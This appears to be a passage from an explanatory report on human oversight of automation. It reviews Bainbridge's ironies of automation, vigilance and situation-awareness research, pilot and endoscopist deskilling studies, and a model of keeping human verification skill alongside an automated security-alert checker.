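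Finally, the operator has to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly gets no such preparation. Something is usually wrong with the plant by then, so the job requires more skill than normal, even though the operator has had less practice.

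A company installs automation because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then asks an operator to monitor those decisions. The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations as they happen and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, but her description doesn't fit every checkpoint. In the alert system, the detector's rule is simple, and an analyst can find information the detector lacks, such as who uses an address.

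Her warning about later generations applies more directly. The first people to monitor automated plants had run them manually, so they had skills their successors would never acquire. Similarly, an analyst who once read login records all day may recognise an attack the detector has missed, while one who has only ever seen alerts may not.

Bainbridge proposed several remedies:

- Alarms should draw attention to rare events, with further alarms to reveal when the first ones have failed.
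- Automation should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is out of control.
- If operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if these are less efficient.
- Where stopping is cheap and safe, the plant should shut down automatically. Where it isn't, and a fault develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic.
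- Operators should control the plant manually for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator.

"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) advises against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting test cases in a reviewer's queue avoids this problem if the automation keeps working normally.

Her paper is mainly an argument, supported by brief references to other people's studies. It also combines several causes that need different remedies. For example, rest can restore an operator's attention but will not help them remember a forgotten procedure.

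### Vigilance

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing signs of submarines. In his clock test, people watched a pointer that moved one step a second around a blank dial. Twelve times each half hour it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key when they saw this. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three.

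In Mackworth's clock test, people still caught over 70% of the jumps at the end of two hours. Bainbridge cited his research for her claim that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her claim is too strong as a summary of the test, but a decline of this size matters a great deal if nothing else would catch the missed signals.

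Watching the alert system's raw events would be much harder. They arrive at a similar pace, slightly more than one a second, but an attack occurs only once every 72 minutes on average, compared with one double jump every two and a half minutes. Unlike a double jump, an attack also may not be recognisable from a single event.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the decline. One is that monotony leaves people understimulated, so their attention drifts. Another is that watching is hard work that uses up mental resources, which fits the high workload and stress that participants often report. A third is that people learn how rare the signals are and become less willing to report one, as they do when searching for rare targets. Experiments have also found that people become less able to tell signals from other events, mainly when events come quickly and people have to compare each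 one with a remembered standard.

These explanations suggest different remedies. More activity should help a bored observer but could make things worse for an exhausted one. Mackworth found that alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest prevented the decline, which is compatible with both explanations.

There is direct evidence that pilots' attention drifts when they use automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked airline pilots in simulated flights, roughly every two minutes, what they were thinking about. The pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 6.9% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make.

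### Situation awareness

An operator can be alert and still not understand what the system is doing. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, did some of the work. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much control people had kept before the failure was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

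Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. An analyst working out why an address has fifty failed logins has to connect the facts, but one reading a finished explanation might not. In its slides, SA Technologies distinguishes two effects of being out of the loop in this way: difficulty noticing that the automation has failed and difficulty working out the state of the system. An alarm can help operators notice the failure, but they may still have difficulty working out the system's state.

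Other experiments also favour keeping people active. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) describes a study by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system manually than when they monitored its automation. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets for pilots, who also did tracking and monitoring tasks by hand. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they made the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer made that decision too. This supports an approval gate over full automation, although the benefit was in the monitoring task, not the weapon decision itself, and the experiment tested only one way of sharing the work.

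Lost situation awareness is easier to restore than lost skill, but restoring it takes time. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to learn what has been happening on the network, that is about half the time criminal intruders took on average to reach a second machine, according to CrowdStrike's figures for 2025. A running log of recent blocks, exams and outages would help the analyst catch up faster.

### Workload

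Automation usually removes the easy, regular work, which may leave the operator with too little to do between events and too much during them. Suppose software resolves 95% of alerts and sends the other 26 a day to the one analyst on duty. The analyst gets about one case an hour and is busy 9% of the time. If the software fails, nearly 22 alerts an hour arrive, but the analyst can handle only 12.

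The average workload makes the job look easy because it includes the quiet hours. A team staffed for that average has no one free to take over the software's share of the work when it fails, but staffing for a failure means several people have almost nothing to do for most of the year.

A computer aid does not always reduce the operator's workload. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. In two other results, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulation. She took this to mean that assistance is most useful when workload is high. Adaptive automation is based on the same reasoning, but operators then have to keep track of which tasks they are doing and which the computer is doing.

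Bainbridge considered boring work that carries great responsibility one of the worst kinds, particularly when people have no chance to acquire the skills they are responsible for using. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

### What airline pilots remember

Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full flight simulator. All 16 had practised flying without an autopilot or flight director in their early training, but only two still did so even occasionally. None still practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

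Casner and colleagues found that the pilots' ability to control the aircraft was mostly intact. The pilots' performance during the arrival and approach was not significantly associated with how much automation they used. Their navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer, six pilots failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one of the 16 completed the whole procedure without a significant error. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but their serious errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were or decide what came next.

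The researchers also secretly disabled the instrument-fault warnings and then introduced faults. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not compare the faulty instrument with the others. Twelve followed a lagging altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight set it off at least four times.

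Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and had more trouble with the airspeed failure. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots might retain their mental skills by actively following what the automation does. The correlation can't confirm this, because some pilots may be less attentive in general. The researchers tested each pilot in a single day's session and had no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so they could not measure how much skill any pilot had lost.

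For an alert system, the mental skills matter most. An analyst is unlikely to forget how to click a button or add a firewall rule. But deciding what to investigate next without an alert to start from is similar to the navigation task that the pilots found difficult.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months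 after.

The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that a drop in several centres and among most of the doctors "points to a genuine change in behavior".

An observational study like this cannot establish that AI caused the change. It had no comparison group of centres that did not adopt AI, so something else that changed over the same winter could explain the result. The patients examined afterwards were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

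Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost skill. They may have come to expect a marker on the screen, or made less effort on days without AI. Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, so a change in effort or habits is at least as plausible. Retraining would not necessarily help a doctor who can still find adenomas but looks less carefully.

The study also does not show that using AI is worse overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 8.1 percentage points higher when doctors used AI. The number of advanced adenomas per examination without AI was almost unchanged, at 0.062 before AI was introduced and 0.063 after. In contrast to Budzyń and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets that study's results as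 evidence that doctors learn from AI over time.

### Why a better checker can weaken its human backup

People may lose skill because an organisation sensibly stops paying to maintain it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff look for errors with help from an automated checker. The organisation chooses how much practice and training to fund, weighing the cost against the harm from missed errors. In the model, skill declines over time and the checker sometimes stops working.

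With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, their illustration uses this relationship:

detection rate = Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

K is the evidence from the staff's special skill, and G is the evidence from the checker, which is zero while the checker is out of service. The 0.25 is the evidence people could contribute without special training. Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and the square root is the d′ of the staff and checker together.

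A better checker reduces how much extra skill improves detection while the checker is working. Raising skill (K) from 0.48 to 1.48 adds about 10 percentage points to detection with the weakest checker in the illustration but only about 0.2 with the strongest. An organisation with the strongest checker therefore has little reason to pay for more skill.

| | Weakest checker | Intermediate | Strongest checker |
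|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's contribution, G | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Skill the organisation keeps, K | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Detection while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Detection when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Detection five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Detection ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

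All of these figures come from a model with invented parameters. The table also shows the worst case for staff skill, because the checker fails after a long period of working.

The strongest checker is still the best of the three on average. Over a long simulated history in which the checker is out of service 20% of the time, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15%. During the failures alone, however, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23% for the one with the weakest. An organisation that wants to minimise its total losses may accept this, but one that must guarantee a minimum level of detection at all times has to keep more skill than the amount that minimises those losses.

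Promising to retrain people after a failure does not provide that guarantee. If skill falls by 10% a month and retraining takes four months to have any effect, the organisation has to start with about 1.37 times the skill it needs (1/0.9³). The organisation can also tolerate more false alarms during the failure. With the strongest checker, accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% raises detection at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

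The central result depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. Gan and Gan acknowledge that some tools instead make expert interpretation more valuable, so a better tool might encourage more training. Their model also leaves out automation bias and loss of situation awareness, which could reduce real performance further. The model is most useful as a warning that good results with the checker running are weak evidence of how well people would do without it.

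### Four jobs in the alert system

The same analyst would develop different abilities in each of the following jobs.

| Job | What the analyst practises | What the analyst sees | What the analyst forgets or never learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the raw feed | Recognising ordinary traffic and spotting changes | A sample of all events, including some the detector would miss | How to investigate a case in depth, since there is no time |
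| Approving each alert | Telling real attacks from common false alarms | Only flagged events, about 3.5% of them real | What unflagged traffic looks like, and how to start without a proposal |
| Handling only exceptions | Diagnosing unusual cases | A few cases that the software could not settle | What routine cases look like, and how to work through a full queue |
| Auditing afterwards | Comparing decisions with their results | Completed cases and, if the audit includes them, unflagged events | How to decide quickly with incomplete evidence |

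An operator who watches the raw feed keeps a broad knowledge of the network but can't check every event. At five seconds per event, one person would see about 5,760 of the day's 100,000 events in a full shift, and these would include just over one attack on average.

With two reviewers on duty at all times, each analyst who approves alerts handles about 86 in a shift, three of them real. Analysts therefore get plenty of practice with false alarms but little with attacks. They also learn less from this practice if they never find out what happened to the cases they rejected. A weekly summary of results could provide the feedback that Bainbridge considered necessary for building knowledge, without confirming every false alarm the moment an analyst closes it.

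The exceptions job is the closest to the one Bainbridge described. It may appeal to an expert because every case is interesting, but a new analyst has no routine cases to learn from. With 26 exceptions a day across three shifts, each analyst handles about nine. If 3.5% of these are real, an analyst sees a real attack about once every three shifts. This is also the job that changes most when the software fails.

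An auditor has time to learn how attacks develop and which of the detector's rules work badly. But an attack is usually over by the time an auditor reviews it, so an auditor who has to take over the live queue may reason well but act too slowly. A team could have its analysts alternate between approving alerts and auditing, since each job teaches things the other doesn't.

### Required practice, drills and rotation

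Some regulators require recent practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter to remain active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, using a simulator where necessary. A US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

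Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. Gan and Gan describe a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. This study was also observational, so it does not show how much a given amount of practice would improve a particular pilot's performance.

The rule for pilots also fits poorly with what Casner and colleagues found. Take-offs and landings mainly exercise control of the aircraft, the skill pilots retained best, and give little practice in navigating without the flight computer. Counting shifts has a similar weakness, because an operator can complete them all without ever diagnosing a serious fault. The annual test of reactor operators partly fills this gap.

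Without records, nobody can tell whether people are practising. In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so.

Simulator drills let people practise events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Gan and Gan cite a review in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific medical skills. But drills don't automatically prepare people for the unexpected. In a study by Casner and colleagues, pilots who reported practising strange instrument readings handled the instrument faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that the pilots' training may have repeated a few familiar failures. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies because people can't simulate faults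 they haven't imagined.

Regular manual work could keep an analyst's knowledge of the network current. Suppose each analyst spends half an hour of every shift sorting raw login events with the detector's flags hidden. At five seconds per event, each session would cover 360 events. Only about one session in 14 would include a real attack, so the team would have to add simulated ones. The practice also takes time from the queue, so teams that are already overloaded are the least able to maintain their skills this way. If the lost time makes each reviewer about 6% slower, the average wait rises from 21 minutes to about an hour with two reviewers, but only from 1.5 to 2 minutes with three.

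Rotation can mean regular breaks from watching, which Mackworth's results support, or moving people between jobs. Moving between jobs has less direct evidence, though it would give analysts practice that no single job provides. Gan and Gan propose judging all such measures by their effect on unaided detection. Borrowing from the reactor rules, they suggest a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test on cases with known answers, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum.

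### Variability and recovery

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that systems work partly because people don't always behave as the designers expected. They distinguish work as imagined, which designers and managers plan for, from work as done. People close the gap by adapting. Training and procedures often aim to make people behave more consistently, but removing human variability would also remove a means of recovery.

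One of their examples comes from a 1996 study of operating theatres. Staff needed to follow rapid changes in blood pressure in patients on a heart bypass machine, but the new monitors did not make this easy. Before each operation, staff had to assign labels, adjust the sensors and rearrange the display to recreate what they came to call the "normal" screen.

A second example is the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software that pilots had not been told about could push the aircraft's nose down. Two fatal crashes followed. The pilots had no suitable script to follow and had no chance to learn how the software behaved. The case shows that human flexibility can achieve little when people lack the information to use it.

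Hollnagel and Dekker make a conceptual argument without new data, and their examples cannot show how often variability helps or harms. The flexibility that lets an analyst postpone a block during an exam also lets a hurried analyst approve one without checking it. Hollnagel and Dekker partly accept this, since they want organisations to keep variability within acceptable limits rather than encourage all of it.

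Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Training people to take over from the alert system could therefore include a drill with an attack that fits none of the prepared response plans. Afterwards, the trainer could ask the analyst why their solution seemed sensible and which parts of the software got in the way.
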